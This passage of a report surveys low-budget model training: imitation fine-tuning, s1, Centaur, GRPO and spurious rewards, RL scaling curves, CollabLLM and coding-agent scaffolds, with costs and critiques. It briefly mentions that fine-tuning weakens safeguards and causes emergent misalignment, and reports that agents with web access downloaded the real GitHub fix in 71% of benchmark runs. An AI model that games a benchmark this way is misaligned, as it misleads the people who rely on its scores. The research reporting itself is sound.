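Tinker charges about 18 times the $2.25 that the formula gives for GPU time on the Qwen run, but this ratio overstates the markup because few small teams keep a GPU as busy as the calculation requires. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates the markup at two to four times for small models, and his company rents out GPUs, so he has no reason to understate it. For large models, Tinker is a bargain. A small team can use it to fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro, which won't fit on any hardware such a team owns, for $320.

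These prices exclude the expensive parts of a project. Trying five learning rates at three ranks takes 15 runs, which cost $615 with the Qwen model. Each test of the result on 700 questions, with 7,000 tokens of reasoning per question, adds about $27. One month of a researcher's time, at $8,000, costs as much as 195 runs. Data can cost more than all of this. Having a doctor paid $100 an hour spend ten minutes correcting each of the 1,700 notes would cost about $28,000.

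Tinker also drops old models. In June 2026 it retired Qwen3-32B and all its Llama models, so users can no longer train or run them there. Anyone who wants to repeat an experiment a year later may have to rent GPUs themselves.

The low cost of fine-tuning also lets other people weaken a model's safeguards. Even well-meant training on a narrow task can make the model behave badly outside that task. The best-known form of this is emergent misalignment.

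### What examples can and can't teach

Fine-tuning on examples easily changes how a model answers, including its format, its tone and when it refuses, but it is much worse at supplying broad knowledge that pretraining left out. The classic evidence is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Seven of its eight authors had built Koala, one of the cheap chatbots that Sernau cited in his memo to Google, so they were testing their own earlier approach.

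"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes fine-tuning GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion parameters on as much as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. The results looked good at first, with crowd workers rating about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Results on tests with right and wrong answers did not match the raters' judgments. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the larger LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The training had mostly changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The raters had given high marks to confident prose and missed the errors in it.

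Narrow imitation worked much better. When the team trained the same LLaMA on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing more than half of the gap with ChatGPT. A small team can therefore use examples to make substantial progress on one specific skill, but not to build a general rival to ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models. This was discouraging for small actors, who can't afford to build them. But the models in the study were weak even by 2023 standards, and the researchers allowed that imitation could be useful to people who already had a strong base model.

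### A thousand examples of reasoning

By January 2025, small teams had strong open-weight models. OpenAI had recently shown with o1 that models could get better results by reasoning at length before answering, but it hadn't published the method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the effect.

The team, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 hard questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed faulty examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring questions that had needed long reasoning. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, for 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs. That is about seven GPU-hours, which *Deep Learning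 for Physicists* (2026) prices at "a few tens of dollars".

They also used a technique they called budget forcing when running the model. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and inserted the word "Wait". The model then continued reasoning and often found a mistake.

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
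|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek's r1-distill, 800,000 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

AIME has only 30 problems. In the first column, training raised the number of correct answers from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added two more. The gain from training is still large despite the small test, and training also raised scores on the other two tests.

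Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that the thousand examples only prompted it to use the ability it already had. Some of their results fit this explanation well. Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, so the model can't have been learning mainly from the answers. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 card-hours instead of seven and raised the AIME score by only one problem. s1 also stayed well behind o1-preview on the science questions, which require factual knowledge as well as long reasoning.

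Other results fit less well with the idea that the examples act only as a prompt. A model trained on a random thousand examples solved only 11 AIME problems, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than that idea would suggest. DeepSeek's model, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, solved about five more problems, which suggests that models learn something further from larger datasets. The recipe may also depend on the starting model. Schulman's team avoided Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in some of its mathematics experiments because their pretraining included data that improves their maths, which makes it hard to tell what later training has added.

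The seven card-hours were a small part of the total cost. The run on the full dataset would cost nearly $800 at $2 an hour, and the team also used Gemini to write 59,000 solutions and Claude to grade attempts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version, s1.1, replaced Gemini's reasoning with reasoning from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1.

The s1 paper is weak evidence for outcome (a), influence on frontier developers, because OpenAI had the idea first and a university team reproduced part of it. It is better evidence of how little it can cost to catch up once a frontier developer has shown that something is possible.

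### Centaur, a model of human choices

Small teams have a clearer advantage when they want something that frontier developers aren't trying to build. Developers want models that give good answers, but some psychologists want a model that chooses as people do, including when people choose badly. Ordinary post-training seems to make models match human behaviour less well, according to a finding by the psychologist Marcel Binz and his colleagues cited in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026).

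The best-known attempt to build such a model, led by Binz, is Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on psychology experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). Its dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, written out as 253.6 million tokens of plain English. A typical passage describes two slot machines, then reports which one the participant picked and what it paid. The team computed the training loss only on the participants' choices.

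They used LoRA at rank 8 on a compressed copy of Llama and trained 0.15% as many parameters as Llama has. Training took about five days on one A100. The formula for training compute, reduced by a third for LoRA, gives 7 × 10^19 FLOP. This implies the card ran at about half its rated peak, which is plausible. At $2 an hour, five days cost $240.

The human work was much larger. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) lists forty authors and reports that they transcribed every experiment by hand. Even at one working day per experiment, that would take 160 working days. Earlier researchers had also recruited the 60,092 participants and made the data public.

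The team tested Centaur on participants kept out of training. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

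Centaur also predicted choices well in some experiments that differed from its training data, including a familiar task whose story now used magic carpets instead of spaceships, and a gambling task with a third option added. On logic problems, which Binz's team had deliberately left out of training, it still beat plain Llama, scoring 1.65 to Llama's 1.92 (lower is better).

This is outcome (d), because psychologists got a tool but there is no documented change in frontier practice. One author worked at Google DeepMind, but that doesn't mean the lab adopted the work.

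### What the critics found

Many psychologists objected to the claims made for Centaur. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that it predicts behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it, and so leads away from a theory of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* is also critical, but calls the dataset a valuable resource.

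A more damaging charge is that Centaur predicts choices without using the description of the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices very badly, but Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When everything except the participants' past choices was deleted, it beat them on two. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a model can exploit such patterns without any information about the task. But every one of these changes made Centaur's predictions worse, so it had been using at least some of the missing text.

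Oh and Gobet tested the criticism more widely in August 2026, using smaller models they had trained on the same data. They kept the wording of each trial but replaced the results and what the participant saw with placeholders. Across 27 experiments, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made them perform worse than chance. These models, at least, rely heavily on what happens in each trial, though Liu and Ding may still be right that the instructions matter too little.

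Oh and Gobet mainly asked whether Centaur needed 70 billion parameters. They trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, each on a single A100 for 3 to 49 hours, at a cost of $6 to $98 at $2 an hour. For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. Fine-tuning lowered the loss of the eight models they compared most closely by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters lowered it by only another 0.019. With a high enough LoRA rank, the 0.6-billion-parameter model matched their reproduction of Centaur.

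On 18 experiments outside the training data, model size mattered a great deal. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 without fine-tuning. This fits the imitation study from three years earlier. Examples made even tiny models good at the tasks those examples covered, but performance elsewhere still depended mostly on the pretrained model.

There is now some evidence that Centaur can help to explain what people do, as well as predict it. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to distinguish between them, and run those experiments on Centaur instead of on people. After each round, the agents rewrote the weaker theory. The 25 rounds took about 24 hours on one GPU, and the Gemini model behind the agents was an additional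 cost.

The researchers then checked the two final theories against ten experiments with real participants. The theories' errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two textbook rules of thumb. Theories from the same kind of search with human participants did slightly better, at 0.018, but the agents had developed those theories on the same experiments used for the check. The research team includes some of Centaur's creators, who have an interest in its success, and Younes Strittmatter, who had helped write a critical evaluation, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025).

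They ran the search only once, on a task close to Centaur's training data. They advise using the model for early rounds, while the competing theories still make clearly different predictions, and bringing in human participants after that.

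## Reinforcement learning on a small budget

Fine-tuning on examples requires good answers written by a person or a stronger model, while reinforcement learning (RL) requires only a way to score the model's own answers. Scoring is automatic and almost free for maths problems with known answers and code with tests. Many small teams took up RL after January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and described how it had trained the model with RL.

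### How GRPO works

Most of these teams use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier. One round of training goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often 8 or 16.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage".
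4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces the mistakes in a correct answer along with the good steps, and relies on thousands of answers to average out the mistakes. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory.

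If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A team therefore needs questions that its starting model sometimes gets right. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single correct answer in eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets +1. Without the division, the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5.

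Most of the cost of reinforcement learning (RL) comes from generating the model's answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each in the training of the OLMo 3 reasoning models. At that length, a batch of 768 answers contains about 7.7 million tokens, as much text as many fine-tuning datasets, and a run can take hundreds of batches. The main RL stage in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) took 1,697 GPU-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, while continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training took 327 combined. At $2 an hour, that is about $4,900 for RL, including the failed attempts, and $650 for the rest.

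### What the money bought

TinyZero, the replication of R1 that made headlines, came from a team at the University of California, Berkeley. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that they had replicated R1 for under $30. That overstates the result, because one number puzzle is a tiny part of what R1 can do. Jiayi Pan, the PhD student who led the work, wrote only that they had reproduced R1-Zero (the version of R1 trained without fine-tuning on examples first) "in the CountDown game". Still, the method worked on a small model at a price almost anyone could afford.

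Later teams mostly worked on competition maths and reported scores on AIME, the 30-problem contest also used to test s1. The table gives published scores and computing costs, with the contest year in brackets.

| Run | Parameters | Computing cost | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (February 2025) | 1.5 billion | $4,500 | 31.5 (2025) |
| Open-RS3 (March 2025) | 1.5 billion | $42 | 46.7 (2024) |
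| VibeThinker-1.5B (November 2025) | 1.5 billion | $7,800 | 74.4 (2025) |
| MiniMax-M1, for comparison | 456 billion | $535,000 | 74.6 (2025) |
| VibeThinker-3B (June 2026) | 3 billion | Not published | 94.3 (2026) |

The figures for DeepScaleR, VibeThinker-1.5B and MiniMax-M1 come from *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the report on VibeThinker-1.5B. It reports that VibeThinker-1.5B got the same score as MiniMax-M1 with 1/300 of the parameters and 1/69 of the post-training cost. But like the prices of the cheap chatbots of 2023, these costs leave out the cost of training the starting models. DeepScaleR and Open-RS3 both started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so much of their reasoning ability came from R1.

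The $42 result is the least reliable. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) retested Open-RS3 on the same AIME problems and got 7.9%, below the 9.2% it measured for the starting model. Luck can't explain the 39-point gap between the retest and the original score. The most likely cause is a difference in test settings, such as the maximum answer length.

VibeThinker-3B probably has the best score of 2026 for a model this small. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *VibeThinker-3B* that it also passed 96.1% of problems from LeetCode programming contests held in April and May, only weeks before they published. The developers work for Sina Weibo, a large Chinese social media company, and haven't disclosed the cost. If the run cost five times as much as the previous model's, it would still have cost less than $40,000.

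RL was only one part of VibeThinker-3B's training. Its developers first fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on solutions written by stronger "teacher" models, then ran a variant of GRPO on maths, code and science in turn. The variant gives the most weight to questions the model gets right about half the time, which counters GRPO's tendency to favour groups of answers that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Raschka points out in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the developers' report doesn't test each stage separately, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from RL. He also notes that the model scored only 70.2 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where several larger models scored above 80. The developers did not train it to use tools, so it is a specialist in problems with checkable answers.

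### When the starting model catches up

RL might teach a model new abilities, or only make it use its existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) investigates this by giving models many attempts at each question, before and after RL. It measures pass@k, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in k attempts.

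The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in maths, coding and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each question in a test. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, is 1 − 0.98^128, or 92%. Now suppose RL raises the chance of solving a question to 90% on half the questions and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@128 falls to 50%.

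Lucky guesses could have inflated the starting models' scores, so Yue's team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one maths set. The starting model solved 25 of these questions and produced at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is even less likely to explain the coding results, because the programs had to pass every test.

The finding matters more for research than for products. Most users see a single answer, so raising a model's success rate from one attempt in fifty to nine in ten is a huge improvement. But a high score after RL doesn't show that a small team has created an ability the starting model lacked. Yue's results suggest that distillation is a better way to do that. A Qwen model trained on R1's answers stayed ahead of its starting model however many attempts each was given, which may also be why VibeThinker's developers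 relied so heavily on teacher models.

Akgül and colleagues found that RL changed the model's most likely next token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and that the new token was nearly always among the starting model's top five candidates. They also report that changing just those tokens in the starting model's output reproduced the RL model's score exactly. This is close to true by definition, since replacing every token on which two models disagree yields the second model's answer. It is more informative that so few tokens differ and that random substitutions at those positions didn't help.

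They then built a cheaper method called ReasonMaxxer, which skips RL's repeated cycle of answering and updating. The starting model answers 50 questions 20 times each, and the software trains a small LoRA adapter on the points where the model was least certain. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way cost $25, and the result averaged 44.0% across six maths tests. An RL-trained version of the same model averaged 43.6%, and they estimate that its training cost $103,000.

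If this holds up, it is the best value of 2026 for a team with almost no money. But the comparison may be unfair to the RL models. One of them solved 74.6% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, but only 5% of another competition set, of which its starting model solved 21.6%. This suggests a fault in the testing.

The main reply to Yue's team is that the RL runs they studied were too short. Nvidia's ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and its developers reported that the model found solution strategies the starting model lacked. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run costs $32,000, which a well-funded nonprofit could afford but a student could not. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. When they had the model write 32 answers per question during training instead of 8, the starting model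 still eventually outperformed the trained one.

Both sides could be right. Akgül's paper cites experiments in which RL produced real gains only on problems that were difficult for the model but within its reach. Short runs on a fixed set of questions soon use up such problems, while a longer run on more varied tasks keeps supplying new ones.

### Rewards at random

*Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), was the other major challenge to small-budget results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the correct rewards with progressively worse ones. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

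| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

So random rewards gave almost three-quarters of the gain from correct scores. On Llama and OLMo models, the same useless rewards mostly helped little or not at all, and sometimes made the models worse. The team also retested two published methods that use very little feedback, and these worked on Qwen but often failed on other models. Researchers who invent a reward, test it only on Qwen and gain 20 points have therefore learned very little about the reward.

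It is still unclear why random rewards work at all. The 2025 paper points to the way Qwen's maths models often reason by writing Python code, even though they can't run it. Before training, 65% of the model's answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, more than 90% used code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* treats this as the main explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because if code answers stayed 60.9% accurate and the others 28.0%, raising the share of code to 90% would lift the total score by only 8 points, from 49.4% to 57.6%.

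The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping in GRPO, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, commonly to about 20% up or down. A token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

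*Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found gains from random rewards in non-Qwen models, and attributes those gains to the strength of the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports different results for different OLMo 2 checkpoints trained on the same answers and the same random rewards. The prompt mattered too, as strings of random tokens had a very different effect when a maths instruction was added. Qwen is probably an extreme case of an effect that can occur in other model families.

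Part of a reported gain can also come from the prompt used to measure the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's maths models are highly sensitive to the prompt's format. Shao's team measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, while Akgül's team measured it at 37.4%. A paper that starts from the lower figure can report a 12-point gain that a better prompt would have produced without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined several RL papers for this problem, argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the latter is given a few worked examples in the prompt.

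### Checks worth paying for

Before believing a result, a funder can ask whether the team has done the following:

- Trained starting models from at least two families, including one other than Qwen.
- Compared the new reward with a random one, and the trained model with a well-prompted starting model.
- Published many-attempt scores alongside single-attempt ones.
- Tested on questions written after the starting model and any teachers were trained.
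- Repeated the training several times with different random seeds, and averaged many answers to each test question.

The last check matters most on short tests. On AIME, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that two samplings of the same model can differ by up to 15 points. That review treats a 3-point gain from a single sampling as noise.

In Shao's own experiments, random and incorrect rewards helped much less on newer questions. On AIME 2024, each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models, the gains from all the weaker rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly did better.

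These checks can cost more than the original experiment. Snorkel, a data company, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to answer financial questions for under $500 a run, according to AI Engineer, not counting the cost of the experts who wrote the tasks. Testing two rewards on two model families with three repeats each takes 12 runs, or about $6,000 at $500 each. For a many-attempt test, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used about 1,012 GPU-hours, or about $2,000 at $2 an hour, to sample 256 answers to each question from four years of AIME. Together, the runs and the test would cost about $8,000, which many small actors can afford, though it is far more than the prices in the headlines.

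VibeThinker-3B does fairly well by these standards. The test questions were recent, and its developers averaged the scores of 64 answers to most maths problems. But they used only one starting model, from the Qwen family, and reported no random-reward comparison, so their results are good evidence about that model and weaker evidence about the method.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Even a carefully checked result may not hold when a frontier developer trains for a thousand times longer. The largest public study of this question is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. The work took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly at Meta, with co-authors from several universities. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out questions that a model answers correctly:

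R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

A hypothetical comparison of two methods shows why the ceiling matters. Both start at 30% and have B = 1.5, but the fast method has M = 1,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 52%, while the slow one has M = 4,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 60%. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the fast method leads by 41% to 33%. After 16,000, it has nearly stopped improving at 52%, and the slow method has reached 57%. A team with a budget of only 1,000 GPU-hours would therefore recommend the fast method, even though the slow one does better with enough compute.

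Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer answers both slowed early progress but led to higher final scores. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Many other choices that researchers argue over mainly affected how quickly the model improved. Three ways of handling GRPO's division by the standard deviation, including leaving it out, performed about equally well.

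Researchers combined the best training choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether early results could predict later ones. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted its score at 100,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so a team can't treat a smaller difference as real.

This is encouraging for small teams, since they can compare methods by their fitted ceilings instead of their early scores. But the fits generally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the curve is unstable. At $2 per GPU-hour, a $30 run lasts 15 GPU-hours, or 1% of that. Khatri's team predicted results at 16,000 GPU-hours using 8,000, which would cost $16,000 at the same rate, and the GB200 cards in the study usually rent for more than $2 an hour.

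The predictions also covered only small increases in compute. Most were for a doubling, and the longest went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, and OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Someone with 8,000 GPU-hours has no tested way to predict results at those scales. Even companies built on open-weight models, such as Cursor, now do RL on budgets most small teams can't match. Khatri's team acknowledges that dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community".

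The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to scores from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one that levels off at a ceiling and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both fit the observed range well, so a team may be unable to tell from a short run whether its method has a ceiling, let alone where it is.

### A reward for good conversation

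A small team has a better chance of finding something new if it rewards behaviour that the big developers have neglected. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, is a good example. It argued that standard training rewards each reply on its own. A model trained this way tends to guess what a vague request means, even when asking a question would lead to a better result a few turns later.

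The training software scores each reply by its likely effect on the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o mini plays the user, and the conversation continues for a few turns. The software then scores the whole conversation on whether it achieved the user's goal, how engaging another model judged it to be, and how much text the user had to read. The reward for the reply is the average score across several such continuations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and cost.

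The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, using PPO and a related method called DPO instead of GRPO. In simulated conversations about editing documents, writing code and solving maths problems, their best models beat the same Llama model prompted to ask questions. The share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. In document editing, an engagement score given by another AI model rose from 62 to 92, but this gain is less convincing because the reward also relied on an AI judge.

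The test with people is more persuasive. The researchers had 201 online workers write a document with help from CollabLLM, plain Llama or the prompted Llama, over at least eight turns. People using CollabLLM finished 10.4% faster than those using plain Llama, and 56.9% of them rated their document very good, compared with 39.3%. The paper's headline 17.6% rise in satisfaction appears to be the gap between those two figures. With about 67 people per assistant, that gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. At $10 per conversation, payments to the workers came to around $2,000.

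CollabLLM also asked too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. But it also asked for clarification on 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. Some participants complained that it asked them to repeat themselves.

The result is outcome (d), with no documented uptake by a frontier developer, even though four of the paper's authors worked at Microsoft. The study also didn't compare CollabLLM with a frontier assistant in tests with real users, the comparison a developer would most want to see before changing its own training.

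## Building software around a model instead of training it

A small team can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and write a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop. This needs no graphics cards, and a large AI company has admitted unusually openly that it copied an outsider in this area. However, the choice of scaffold now affects scores on standard coding tests much less than it did in 2024.

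### One task through the loop

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, described an early scaffold for fixing bugs in real software. One of their examples involves a 3,093-line file of code for solving equations in whole numbers. A run on a task like this goes roughly as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, a list of commands and a worked example from another task.
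2. The model writes a short thought and one command, such as a search for a function's name.
3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model.
4. The model opens the file, and the scaffold shows it up to 100 numbered lines at a time.
5. The model replaces lines 404 to 407 with code that includes the missing check. If the new code has a syntax error, the scaffold discards the edit and asks for another.
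6. The model runs a test. If the test fails, the error message goes into the record and the model tries again. If it passes, the model submits the change and the loop ends.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the record of earlier steps each time. Its length is one of the builder's main decisions. SWE-agent shortened every result except the last five to a single line. Other scaffolds condense the record only when it gets too long, and some also save notes in files for later sessions.

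The builder also chooses the model's tools, and adding a tool can hurt performance. Yang's team tried a search command that showed matches one at a time, as a person's text editor does. The model tended to page through every match until it reached its spending limit or filled its context window, and it solved fewer tasks than with no search command.

Every scaffold needs a stopping rule, because a failing model may keep running indefinitely. SWE-agent stopped a run once it had cost $4 and submitted whatever edits existed by then. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of three open-weight models in three scaffolds, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one. A limit somewhat above the length of a typical successful run should therefore save money without losing many solutions.

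The last decision is when to require a person's approval. In Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, a component called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user. Executives told reporters that people who have to approve every small step start approving without looking, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Vats and Golev point out in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) that someone supervising an agent has to read its pointless steps as well as the useful ones, if only to confirm that they did no damage.

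### What changing only the scaffold does

In 2024 a good scaffold made a large difference. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 bug-fixing tasks, once with an ordinary command line and once with SWE-agent's commands. SWE-agent raised the share of tasks solved from 11% to 18% and the average cost of a solved task from $1.46 to $1.67. (Their paper's introduction gives a larger gain, 10.7 points, because it compares SWE-agent with a command-line agent that had no worked example in its prompt.) Spending was limited to $4 per task, so a full run could cost at most $1,200, which a university group can afford.

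The most careful comparison of 2026, Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much less. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions and many tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line. They also reran every model under the same conditions to see how much scores vary by chance. The table shows four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs. Where there are several scores, each is from a separate run.

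| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Average cost per task, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | Run on local hardware |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 1.95, 1.02 and 0.54 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 0.31, 0.35 and 0.41 yuan |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 | $0.42, $0.39 and $0.39 |

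No scaffold performed best with every model. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

Some real differences remained, but they depended on the pairing of model and tool. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. The likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't prompt the model to continue when an answer hits the length limit, a problem a small team could fix in an afternoon.

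The choice of scaffold affects cost more than it affects how many tasks a model solves. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved. Vats and Golev found a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar pattern for larger open models. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in which tasks succeeded, but Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A small actor paying by the token may benefit more from halving its bill than from scoring one point higher on a test.

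Other studies report bigger effects on scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which five scaffolds running the same model differed by 27.4 points. But one of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one, so part of that spread came from how well the researchers had connected each scaffold to the test.

A funder can reasonably ask for a rerun and a large set of tasks, since a test on 45 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting even a 13-point difference. With 445 tasks, researchers can detect a 5-point difference four times in five. Each 445-task run on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs about 65 yuan ($9), so comparing two scaffolds with two runs each costs less than $40. The agents also need to be offline, because when Liu and Han first gave theirs web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs downloaded the real fix from GitHub, where the projects keep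 their code.

### Why the advantage shrank

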